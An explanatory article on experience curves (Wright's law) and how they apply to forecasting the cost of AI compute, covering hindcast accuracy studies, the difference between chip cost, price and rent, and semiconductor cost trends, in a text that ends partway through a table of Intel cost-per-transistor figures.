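# Experience curves and the cost of AI compute, in silicon and beyond

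## What is an experience curve, and what is the cost of AI compute?

An experience curve is a rule that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made, called cumulative production, doubles. It is also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, the American aircraft engineer who published it in 1936. Companies have used it to set prices, governments to justify support for young industries, and forecasters to estimate a technology's cost ten or twenty years ahead.

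AI compute is the calculation done to train and run AI systems. Most of it takes place on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The price of compute limits how large a system a given budget can train, so many forecasts of AI progress include a forecast of that price. An experience curve is one way to forecast it, but this method requires a cost per unit, and the possible figures for AI compute differ by a factor of ten or more.

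### From aircraft to semiconductors

In 1922, Wright began studying how the cost of aircraft varied with quantity, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). He was director of engineering at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, and he plotted cost against each aircraft's place in the production sequence. The points formed a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened, which became a straight line on logarithmic axes. He had little data. One of his series ended before the 150th aircraft and another before the 40th, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*.

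Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, fewer design changes interrupted them, the factory spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that these are almost exactly the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory. Smith, however, was writing about the scale of production at one moment, not accumulated experience. Experience curves still leave it unclear whether costs fall because a firm is producing at large scale or because it has produced a lot over time.

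The pattern soon became a planning tool in the aircraft industry. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) explains that the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Engineers called this an 80% curve, a confusing name because each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour per plane by 20%. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that military buyers were already relying on the idea at least a decade before Wright's paper.

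The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) extended the rule beyond aircraft manufacturing. In 1966, while analysing costs for a large semiconductor manufacturer, it compared industry prices with accumulated industry volume. For many products, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 25% with each doubling of accumulated volume. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, by BCG's founder, Henderson, says the firm chose the name "experience curve" to distinguish it from the older learning curve, which covered only labour hours rather than all costs. BCG based its strategic advice on the idea that the company with the largest market share accumulates experience fastest, so it should end up with the lowest costs. Decades later, BCG gave the typical fall as 20 to 30% per doubling.

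The prices of most products have not fallen along an experience curve, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, which gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Henderson therefore went too far in thinking that the effect was present in every business and every element of cost. Another problem is that his evidence consisted of prices, which do not always move with costs. In one group of semiconductors, prices stood still for long periods before dropping steeply. Costs were probably falling all along while the sellers kept the difference as profit.

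### The formula and its rival

In symbols the rule is

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w, the experience exponent, sets how steeply cost falls. Replace x with 2x and the cost becomes B × (2x)^(−w), which equals 2^(−w) times the old cost. The starting point x has dropped out, so every doubling multiplies cost by the same number. The percentage saved, 1 − 2^(−w), is the learning rate. Aircraft engineers sometimes spoke of the "Minus One-third Curve", a name that appears beside the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" in the RAND Corporation's study *An Airframe Production Function*. The two names agree: an exponent of one-third gives 2^(−1/3), or 0.79.

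Suppose the first unit of a product costs $100 and w is 0.322, which makes the learning rate 20%. The second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs $10.74. Cutting the cost by another 20% requires 1,024 more units, as many as the firm has made so far. Progress therefore looks slow late in a product's life even when the rule still holds, and a technology with fast-growing sales can get cheap quickly at a modest learning rate.

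Real data don't follow the formula exactly. Mishina fitted it to Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle and found an exponent of 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%. The first five production aircraft, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each; by August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Then Boeing began to wind production down, and in December 1944 each aircraft took 21,357 hours. The formula cannot produce this rise, because its only variable is cumulative production, x, which was still increasing.

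Wright's version used the average cost of all units made so far, while later studies mostly use the current cost of a unit, as do the learning rates below. Old and new estimates may therefore not be directly comparable. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and the first 20 an average of $90, so units 11 to 20 must average $80.

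The main alternative to the experience curve is the time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much is produced. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write it as cost = B × e^(−mt), where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. They call it a generalised Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

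The two rules often produce the same numbers. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Wright's formula makes cost fall exponentially with time, at the rate m = w × g. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to Devendra Sahal, and found roughly exponential growth in almost all of their 62 technologies. The rules give different predictions only when the growth rate changes. If cumulative production of the product with the 20% learning rate grows by 40% a year, its cost falls by 10.3% a year, and either rule fits. If growth now slows to 10% a year, the time trend still puts cost at 34% of today's level in ten years, while the experience curve puts it at 74%.

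The two rules forecast about equally well in tests on past data. It is harder to tell which one describes the cause, because lower prices also attract more buyers and so raise production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs drove orders, and output soared and then collapsed. Unlike in the B-17 case, the hours needed for Ford's M-20 armoured car kept falling after monthly output had dropped sharply. Across their data, experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost. Fitting a curve to production alone will therefore tend to attribute to production some savings that would have come anyway.

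### What is inside an accelerator

An accelerator combines several products, made by different companies, in one package. *AI chip components documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides it into three main parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a common base. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced logic dies and controls nearly all of the packaging capacity, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Each part has its own production history, so each may have its own experience curve.

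"Beyond silicon" refers to replacing the silicon in the working parts of a chip with another material. Some candidates, such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide, are already sold in other kinds of chip and have a price history. Others, such as carbon nanotubes, are still mostly confined to the laboratory. For AI compute, the candidates would mostly replace silicon in the logic die, which is a small part of the total cost. In Nvidia's B200 accelerator, the two logic dies cost about $900 out of roughly $6,400 for the whole module, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Even if the replacement dies were free, the production cost would fall by only about a seventh. The benefit of a new material would therefore have to come mainly from more calculations per chip or lower power use.

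### Cost, price and rent

"The cost of AI compute" can mean any of three dollar figures. Production cost is what the manufacturer spends to make a chip. The selling price is what a buyer pays for it. The rental price is what a customer pays to use it for an hour in someone else's data centre.

A chip's production cost and selling price are far apart. The B200 costs $6,400 to make and sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000, a gross margin of around 80%. TechRadar cites an estimate from the investment firm Raymond James that the H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, cost $3,320 to produce, compared with a selling price of $25,000 to $40,000 at the height of demand. The selling price of a chip also varies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the range of $30,000 to $40,000 in a television interview, but later explained that the price would vary because the company prefers to sell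 whole systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*.

Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so there is no sale price to observe. Epoch AI's price comparisons instead use what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which has no counterpart in the TPU figure.

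Rental prices also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

### From a chip price to FLOP per dollar

A chip is a poor unit for an experience curve because one chip today does the work of many older ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the P100, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Each calculation has therefore become about 37 times cheaper.

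Researchers therefore measure compute in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The usual measure is price-performance, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines as FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI puts its 2023 price at $30,000, which gives about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.

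To estimate the cost of a training run, a forecaster needs total FLOP per dollar, which requires two more assumptions, the chip's working life and its utilisation. Utilisation is the average share of theoretical peak performance that the chip achieves, allowing for idle hours and time spent waiting on memory or other chips. If an H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s runs for four years (about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds) at one-third utilisation, it performs 10^15 × 1.26 × 10^8 × 1/3, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At a price of $30,000, that is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

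That figure covers the accelerator alone. It leaves out the server around it, the network, the cooling, the electricity and the building. It also moves a good deal when the assumptions change, one at a time, as follows:

| Assumption | FLOP per dollar | Multiple of base case |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: $30,000, four years, one-third utilisation | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
| Price of $26,000 (Epoch AI's figure for 2025) | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.2 |
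| Six years of use | 2.1 × 10^18 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation of one-half | 2.1 × 10^18 | 1.5 |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2 |
| Production cost of $3,320 in place of the price | 1.3 × 10^19 | 9 |
| Rent of $2.74 an hour in place of the price | 4.4 × 10^17 | 0.3 |

The choice among cost, price and rent matters by far the most, since the last two rows differ by a factor of 29 for the same chip. Spread over four years, $30,000 comes to about 86 cents an hour, less than a third of the October 2026 rent. The rest of the rent, which the base case omits, has to cover everything around the chip, hours when no customer wants it, and the provider's profit. The rental row slightly understates what renting buys, because it assumes one-third utilisation and a customer who pays only for hours in use should manage more. At one-half, a rented H100 yields 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, still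 less than half the base case.

For an experience curve, though, the level of utilisation or profit margin matters less than whether it changes over time. Assuming that utilisation is one-third every year changes B but not the learning rate. Profit margins, however, can change quickly. If Nvidia's margin on a chip that costs $6,400 to make fell from 80% to 60%, the price would drop from $32,000 to $16,000 with no change in production cost. On a 20% experience curve, a fall of that size takes about three doublings of cumulative production.

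## How accurate are experience-curve forecasts?

A curve can fit past costs closely and still forecast badly, so researchers test forecasting rules with hindcasts. They fit a rule using only the data up to some past year, then use it to forecast the cost in a later year whose cost is already known. Repeating this for many years and products shows how large the errors usually are. In these tests, experience curves are useful for forecasts a few years ahead but are only rough guides after ten or twenty. In the larger tests, they forecast barely better than a time trend.

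### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly figures on cost and output for 62 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, solar cells and beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six rules from earlier work, which differ in the factors used to predict unit cost.

| Rule | What unit cost depends on | How it did in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
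| Wright's law (experience curve) | Cumulative production | Best, by a small margin |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production up to the year before | About the same |
| Generalised Moore's law (time trend) | The calendar year | Slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
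| Nordhaus | The calendar year and cumulative production | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

Goddard's rule attributes all cost savings to the scale of current production. Its forecasts a few years ahead were less accurate than those of Wright's law, which suggests that firms also learn from past output. But the gap was small, so scale probably explains a good deal of the savings.

Combining the two main rules, which predict cost from time and from cumulative production, can make forecasts worse. In most industries time and cumulative production rise together, so a regression cannot separate their effects. It can assign a large effect to one and an opposite effect to the other, and these cancel out in the data used for fitting but not afterwards. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's rule, which combines the two, after it produced large, erratic errors, and compared the other five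 rules on 37,745 forecast errors.

Forecast errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, so predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half. The square root of the error started at about 0.17 and grew almost linearly, by about 0.025 for each further year. A typical forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Switching to another of the five rules changes these figures little. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules.

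The test design also favored Wright's law. To forecast the cost in 1990, for example, the researchers used the actual cumulative production in 1990. A real forecaster would have to estimate that production, and any mistake would add to the forecast error. Forecasting from a time trend avoids this problem because it needs only the date.

### Why the two rules nearly tie

Steady growth in cumulative production turns an experience curve into a time trend, and Sahal showed in 1979 that the argument also runs the other way. Suppose that cost falls steadily over time, for whatever reason, while cumulative production rises steadily:

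cost = B × e^(−mt)

x = A × e^(gt)

Here m is the yearly rate of decline in cost, g is the yearly growth rate of cumulative production, x, and A is cumulative production at the start. The second equation gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into the first gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is an experience curve with w = m/g. The experience exponent equals the yearly decline in cost divided by the yearly growth of cumulative production, a result known as Sahal's identity. The derivation doesn't assume that production affects cost, so an experience curve will appear whenever cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially, even if the two trends are unrelated.

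The identity holds well in real data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates the three quantities separately for 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. The price of solar modules fell at a rate of 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.318 (both rates are in natural logarithms), which gives an exponent of 0.381, compared with 0.380 when measured directly. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, the calculated exponent is 0.70 and the measured one is 0.68. The match is looser for laser diodes, at 0.36 and 0.27, because their production grew erratically.

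An experience-curve exponent can mean little, as the American milk series shows. Its measure of performance, used in place of cost, improved by about 2% a year, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7%. Taken literally, the resulting exponent of about 2.6 means that cost falls by 83% each time cumulative production doubles, and a doubling would take about a century at that rate. It is much more natural to conclude that dairy farming improved for reasons that had little to do with cumulative production.

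Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly production does not, because one unusual year changes a long-running total only slightly. For primary magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for production and 0.21 for cumulative production. This smoothness makes it hard to tell whether costs follow cumulative production or time. Telling them apart would require many products whose growth clearly changed course, and Nagy and colleagues did not have enough of them.

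### An error range for a single forecast

An average error over 62 technologies is of limited help in forecasting one product, because some prices are far more erratic than others. Farmer and Lafond (*How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015) worked out how wide the error range around a time trend should be for a given technology. Lafond and colleagues then did the same for experience curves.

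Their model describes yearly changes in cost:

change in ln(cost) = −w × change in ln(x) + random shock

The usual method fits a line through cost levels, which implies that a price above the line will soon return to it. The model of yearly changes treats shocks as permanent, so its forecast starts from the latest price. Nagy and colleagues started theirs on the fitted line, and their forecast for solar electricity dropped sharply in its first year because recent costs had been above the line. When Lafond and colleagues fitted lines to cost levels, about half of the technologies showed a statistical warning sign of a spurious relationship. For time trends, Farmer and Lafond found that the version with permanent shocks also forecasts better on average, especially at short range.

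The variance V of the forecast error, measured in the logarithm of cost, is approximately

V = σ² × (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/(T − 1))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.
- ρ is the extent to which one year's shock carries over into the next. Lafond and colleagues use 0.19 for every technology, the average in their data.
- τ is the number of years ahead.
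- T is the number of years of past data.

In the last bracket, the first τ stands for new shocks, which add up year after year. The term τ²/(T − 1) comes from error in the estimated exponent, which makes the forecast drift further from the truth every year. A longer record makes the estimate more certain. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5.7 with 37 years of data and 10 with only six, so a short price history widens the range considerably, even if its prices look regular.

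Lafond and colleagues checked the method with hindcasts that each used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the theory implied. Forecasts from experience curves and from time trends usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The experience curve did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons, and it again had the advantage of using actual future production.

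The theory also shows when an experience curve should beat a time trend, assuming that production does drive cost. The experience curve does best when production growth has varied a lot, because the variation makes it possible to measure the exponent accurately. Steady growth leaves the exponent poorly measured, even though it makes a technology look easy to forecast.

### Two five-year forecasts

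DRAM and solar modules are useful to compare because both became much cheaper, but one had a far more erratic price. The median forecast depends on the experience-curve exponent w and on r, the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. For DRAM, w is 0.680 and r is 0.634, so over five years the logarithm of the price changes by −0.680 × 0.634 × 5 = −2.156. The forecast price is therefore e^(−2.156), or about 12%, of its starting value.

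For the range, σ is 0.380 and T is 37. The variance is 0.380² × 1.367 × 5.694 = 1.124, so the standard deviation is 1.06. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side, from −4.23 to −0.08 in logarithms, or from 1.4% to 93% of the starting price.

| | DRAM | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data (T) | 37 | 41 |
| Experience exponent (w) | 0.680 | 0.380 |
| Learning rate | 38% | 23% |
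| Yearly growth of cumulative production | 89% | 37% |
| Standard deviation of yearly shocks (σ) | 0.380 | 0.145 |
| Median price after five years, as a share of today's | 12% | 55% |
| 95% range | 1.4% to 93% | 25% to 120% |
| Chance that the price is higher than today's | 2% | 7% |

The DRAM forecast is far less precise than the one for solar modules. Its highest plausible price is more than 60 times the lowest, compared with about five times for solar modules. But DRAM is less likely than solar modules to be more expensive in five years than it is now, because its price falls so steeply on average. A rise within a single year is much more common. On the same figures, the price of DRAM should go up in about one year out of eight, and it did so recently.

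Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, each extra 0.10 in the yearly rate of decline went with about 0.08 more in the standard deviation of yearly changes. They suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Forecasts for any product whose price falls as quickly as that of computer hardware should therefore include a wide range.

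Even these ranges are too narrow for practical use, because they assume that cumulative production keeps growing at exactly its past rate. For DRAM, that means a 24-fold increase in five years. If the growth rate r were half as high, the median price after five years would be 34% of today's price instead of 12%. The ranges also depend on ρ. Lafond and colleagues tried several ways of choosing it, and some gave about 0.4, which would raise the top of the DRAM range from 93% to 117%.

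The 12% is also a median. Prices cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so unusually high prices pull the average up, to about 20% of the starting price for DRAM. The average is the better figure for someone budgeting for many purchases. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2006) found the same effect in hindcasts, where the forecasts were right on average in logarithms but too low in money.

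### A more favourable result

Alberth's study covered 12 technologies, including gas turbines, nuclear plants, ethanol and Ford's Model T. He measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production, not years. One doubling typically took two to six years, and forecast errors one doubling ahead were symmetrical and centred on zero. The average error was still close to zero six doublings ahead, though only four technologies had enough data for that test.

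Governments usually want to know how much money it will take to make a new technology competitive, and a good cost forecast didn't necessarily help them estimate this. Alberth tested this on Brazilian ethanol, using the price of petrol as the target. Buyers had paid about 70% of the total extra cost before the curve could forecast that total to within a factor of ten. The curve is almost flat near the target price, so a small error in the learning rate moves the break-even point a long way. Alberth notes that an error of two percentage points is enough to cause very large mistakes.

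In a later article, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) also tried time as the explanatory variable and found forecasts from cumulative capacity "vastly superior". The two larger studies found a near tie. The choice of technologies may partly explain the difference. If the article used much the same 12 as the earlier report, they included laser diodes, whose production grew very unevenly, and an experience curve should have the advantage when growth is uneven. Measuring the horizon in doublings may also have contributed. The near tie seems the safer guide, since it comes from 51 and 62 technologies and from yearly horizons, which a forecaster needs to predict costs for a particular date.

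### Does production cause the fall in cost?

An experience curve assumes that production lowers cost, but part of the link may come from lower prices increasing sales. The direction of cause hardly matters for a forecast that assumes steady growth, but it matters a great deal when growth speeds up or slows down, or when someone proposes to make a product cheaper by producing more of it.

The economist William Nordhaus, one of whose rules failed in the hindcasts above, set out the problem in a small model, which Lafond and colleagues explain in their study of wartime production. It has one equation for cost and one for yearly output:

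cost = C × x^(−b) × e^(−at)

output = D × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

In the first, b is the true effect of experience and a is the rate at which cost would fall anyway, for example through advances in other industries. In the second, ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price. C and D are constants. If output and cumulative production both grow steadily, a researcher who fits an ordinary experience curve will find the exponent

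w = (a + b × d)/(d + a × ε)

This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose instead that experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Cost falls by 5% a year because of outside advances, demand would be flat at a constant price, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 3%. Output then grows by about 15% a year, and w is 0.05/0.15, or one-third. The researcher finds a learning rate of 21%, close to the figure Wright found for aircraft, even though the makers learn nothing from production. A government subsidy for production would not lower this product's cost.

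Adding a time trend to the regression rarely solves the problem, because the data rarely allow a researcher to separate time from cumulative production. Nordhaus's combined rule failed for the same reason. The wartime study avoids this difficulty because output rose and fell with military need, not price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 price was one of 12 criteria officials used to place contracts. By March 1942 they had three criteria, and price was not among them.

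The study uses three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second has the unit costs of 523 military products early and late in the war. The third has contract price indices for branches of the War Department. When the researchers estimated the effects of experience and time together, the time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labour hours, 60% of the fall in unit costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices, and experience accounted for the rest. With the time trend included, a doubling of cumulative production cut labour hours by 14%, unit costs by 4% and contract prices by 7%.

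The result for labour hours is the firmest. It barely changed when the researchers allowed each product its own time trend, whereas the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. They also had to estimate how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, and other plausible estimates would raise the time trend's share to as much as 70%. Experience seems to cut costs, but the half-and-half split is a rough average over products that differed widely. Wartime factories also mass-produced largely fixed designs, while makers of many modern products, including accelerators, bring out a new design every year or two.

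If a product has a fitted learning rate of 20% but half of its past cost decline came from the passage of time, doubling its cumulative production through subsidies would cut its cost by about 11%. In the earlier example of slowing growth, the experience curve put this product's cost at 74% of today's level and the time trend put it at 34%. An even split gives 50%.

Some technologies have improved considerably with hardly any production experience, according to a study by Funk and Magee cited in Lafond and colleagues (2017). A later study by Magee and others measured experience by the number of patents filed each year. In fields where patenting did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially, so they followed a time trend but not an experience curve. Patents are a poor stand-in for factory output, so this does not show that production is irrelevant, but it does count against using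 an experience curve for a technology still in the laboratory, where progress can be fast while cumulative production is close to zero.

### The technologies that are missing

The data in all of these tests overrepresent successful technologies, because researchers need years of cost and output records, and people rarely keep those for products that fail. Lafond and colleagues (2017) took most of their series from published experience curves, which cover technologies that someone had already thought worth plotting. Alberth acknowledges that every technology in his sample had some success.

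Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and deliberately dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They also included Brazilian ethanol and combined-cycle gas power, although both are among Alberth's 12, so whether a technology appears to be improving can depend on the data series. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to drop using each one's complete record, including the years that the hindcasts treat as unknown. Even for the technologies they kept, progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

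This bias matters less when a product has a long price record, because the forecast then uses that product's own learning rate and shocks. It matters most for new products, where the forecaster has to borrow a typical learning rate from other technologies. The usual choice is about 20%, a figure that goes back to the early aircraft studies. Lafond and colleagues (2017) consider those early examples almost certainly a result of sample bias.

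## Did silicon chips keep to the curve?

For about four decades silicon chips got cheaper along an experience curve, with a learning rate roughly twice the usual 20%. From about 2004 their price and performance improved much more slowly, and by 2015 one large manufacturer said its newest transistors cost more than the previous ones. Industry revenue per transistor was still falling by 32% a year in 2019, but memory dominates that average. The price of DRAM memory then rose steeply from late 2025, and the rise in early 2026 alone was larger than the fitted curve allows in a whole year.

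### Moore's cheapest chip

Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. Components are mostly transistors, the switches that do a chip's work. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains the trade-off. When Moore wrote, most of a chip's cost was its package, which cost the same however many components the chip held, so adding components lowered the packaging cost of each one. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size the yield, the share of chips that work, drops sharply.

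Suppose a chip costs $1 to make and package. With 10 components and a yield of 90%, each working component costs 11 cents. With 50 components and a yield of 60%, it costs 3.3 cents. With 100 components and a yield of 20%, the cost rises to 5 cents, so components are cheapest at around 50 per chip.

Better manufacturing raises the yield of large circuits, which increases the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore plotted this number against time at five points from 1959 to 1964, drew a line through them and extended it for a decade. The number was 50 or 60 in 1965, and he projected about 65,000 for 1975, a doubling every year. He also expected the cost of each component to fall by 37% a year, to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

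Moore expected chips to get bigger. He did not assume that components would shrink, because he thought existing methods could already draw them finely enough. In 1975 he reviewed the record and found that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. Chips had become 20 times larger and components 32 times denser. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, such as squeezing unused space out of the layout. He thought makers had nearly exhausted such improvements, so he cut his forecast to a doubling every two years.

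### How a transistor became cheaper

By 1975 the main expense was processing the wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds many chips at once. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks the cost of a transistor down in a way that amounts to

cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit of wafer area ÷ yield) × area per transistor

The area per transistor fell fastest. Chip makers introduce new manufacturing technology in generations called nodes, and each node historically made the smallest feature on a chip about 30% narrower. Shrinking both the width and length of a feature by 30% cuts its area roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the same wafer holds twice as many transistors. If wafer costs stay level and a node arrives every three years, the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year. In the mid-1990s the industry moved to a node every two years, which raises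 the annual decline to almost 30%.

Wafer costs stayed roughly level, although each node needed more expensive equipment. Processing cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, but rising yields offset much of the increase. Makers also switched occasionally to larger wafers, which spread the cost of many steps over more chips. The last switch, around 2002, was from 200 to 300 millimetres across and gave each wafer 2.25 times the area. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to follow in 2012, but nobody had introduced them by 2020.

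Yield improves as a factory gains experience with a particular chip, and this part of chipmaking looks most like Wright's original learning curve. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first and less than 10% later. Raising the share of working chips from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each one to a ninth. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume alone, and finds that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process out of the plant that developed it.

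### The fitted learning rates

The transistor series that Lafond and colleagues used covers 38 years, during which the price fell by about 39% a year while cumulative production grew by about 79% a year. The experience exponent is 0.849, which corresponds to a learning rate of 44%, meaning that the price fell by 44% with each doubling of cumulative production. The learning rate for DRAM is 38%.

Such a curve covers many generations of chip. Irwin and Klenow studied individual generations, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips, using quarterly shipments by 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992. The makers did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices with a model in which a firm with a larger market share earns a larger margin. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.8%, for example, a firm with a fifth of the market has a cost equal to 89% of the price. That cost is net of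 the future savings the firm gains by learning from today's output.

Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20% within a generation of chips, below the 28% that economists commonly quoted. They traced the 28% figure to a 1974 magazine article and a government study that compared average prices with total output. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a competitor making one, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. But competitors together usually made more than three times as much as any single firm, so each firm learned more from the rest of the industry's production than from its own. This gives some support to the usual practice of plotting costs against the whole industry's output.

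Little of the learning carried over to the next generation. The carryover was marginally significant in two of the seven generations and absent from the others. If experience saved only about 20% per doubling and mostly started again with each new chip, much of the 38% must have come from moving between generations, each of which typically stored four times as much as the one before. New nodes made that possible, and the industry coordinated their timing through shared research plans. Fitting one experience curve to the whole history of DRAM therefore treats savings that came partly from research and planning as the result of production. The curve should fit badly if new nodes are delayed while output keeps growing.

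### Prices and performance after 2004

Speed stalled first. Smaller transistors had also switched faster, but around 2004 chips became too hot to run any faster without expensive cooling. Chipmakers began putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them. On standard tests, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year on whole-number calculations and 64% on non-integer ones between 1995 and 2000. From 2000 to 2004 both rates were about a third a year, and from 2005 to 2016 they were 17% and 25%.

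Chip prices are hard to compare over time because a newer chip may do more at the same price. Flamm therefore estimated how much of each Intel processor's price reflects features such as speed, number of processors, memory and power use, and built an index of the price changes those features don't explain.

| Period | Flamm's index, yearly change | US producer price index, yearly change |
|---|---|---|
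| December 2001 to April 2004 | −49.6% | −47.1% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | −9.6% | −25.2% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | −35.4% | −29.0% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | −13.3% | −10.7% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | −3.5% | −4.2% |

The slowdown was milder for chips made by foundries, the contract manufacturers that serve other companies. The quality-adjusted price of a finished wafer fell by 16% in 2005 and by 8% in 2010.

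Not everyone accepts that the fall in processor prices slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated that prices fell 42% a year in both 2000–2004 and 2009–2013. They judged quality by test scores alone and used only prices from a processor's first year on sale. Flamm objects that features affect both a chip's speed and the cost of making it, so an index has to include them. In his simulated market, prices fell by $10, but an index based on speed alone showed a fall of $75. Sawyer and So kept the first-year prices but added the features, and found a much smaller fall.

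The slowdown is therefore probably real, but the lowest rates in the table may exaggerate it. These rates are based on Intel's list prices, which the company rarely changed after about 2010, and large customers may have received undisclosed discounts. Flamm compared list prices with internet shop prices and found no sign that the relationship between them had changed, but his shop prices end in 2010. Intel was also trying to raise its profit margins by then, so it may have kept part of the savings from cheaper manufacturing. In that case, costs were falling faster than prices.

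### Cost per transistor at recent nodes

Intel gave investors its own figures for manufacturing cost per transistor in 2012 and again in 2015. The two versions disagree about the same years. In the table, both are set to 100 for the 90-nanometre node. (Names such as "14-nanometre" once referred to a measurement on the chip but no longer do.)

| Node and year of first product | 2012 version | 2015 version |
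|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 100 | 100 |
| 65 nm, 2006 | 49 | 71 |
| 45 nm, 2007 | 28 | 50 |
| 32 nm, 2010 | 18 | 36 |
| 22 nm, 2012 | 11 | 26 |
| 14 nm, 2014 | | 16 |
| 10 nm, 2019 | | 9 (forecast) |

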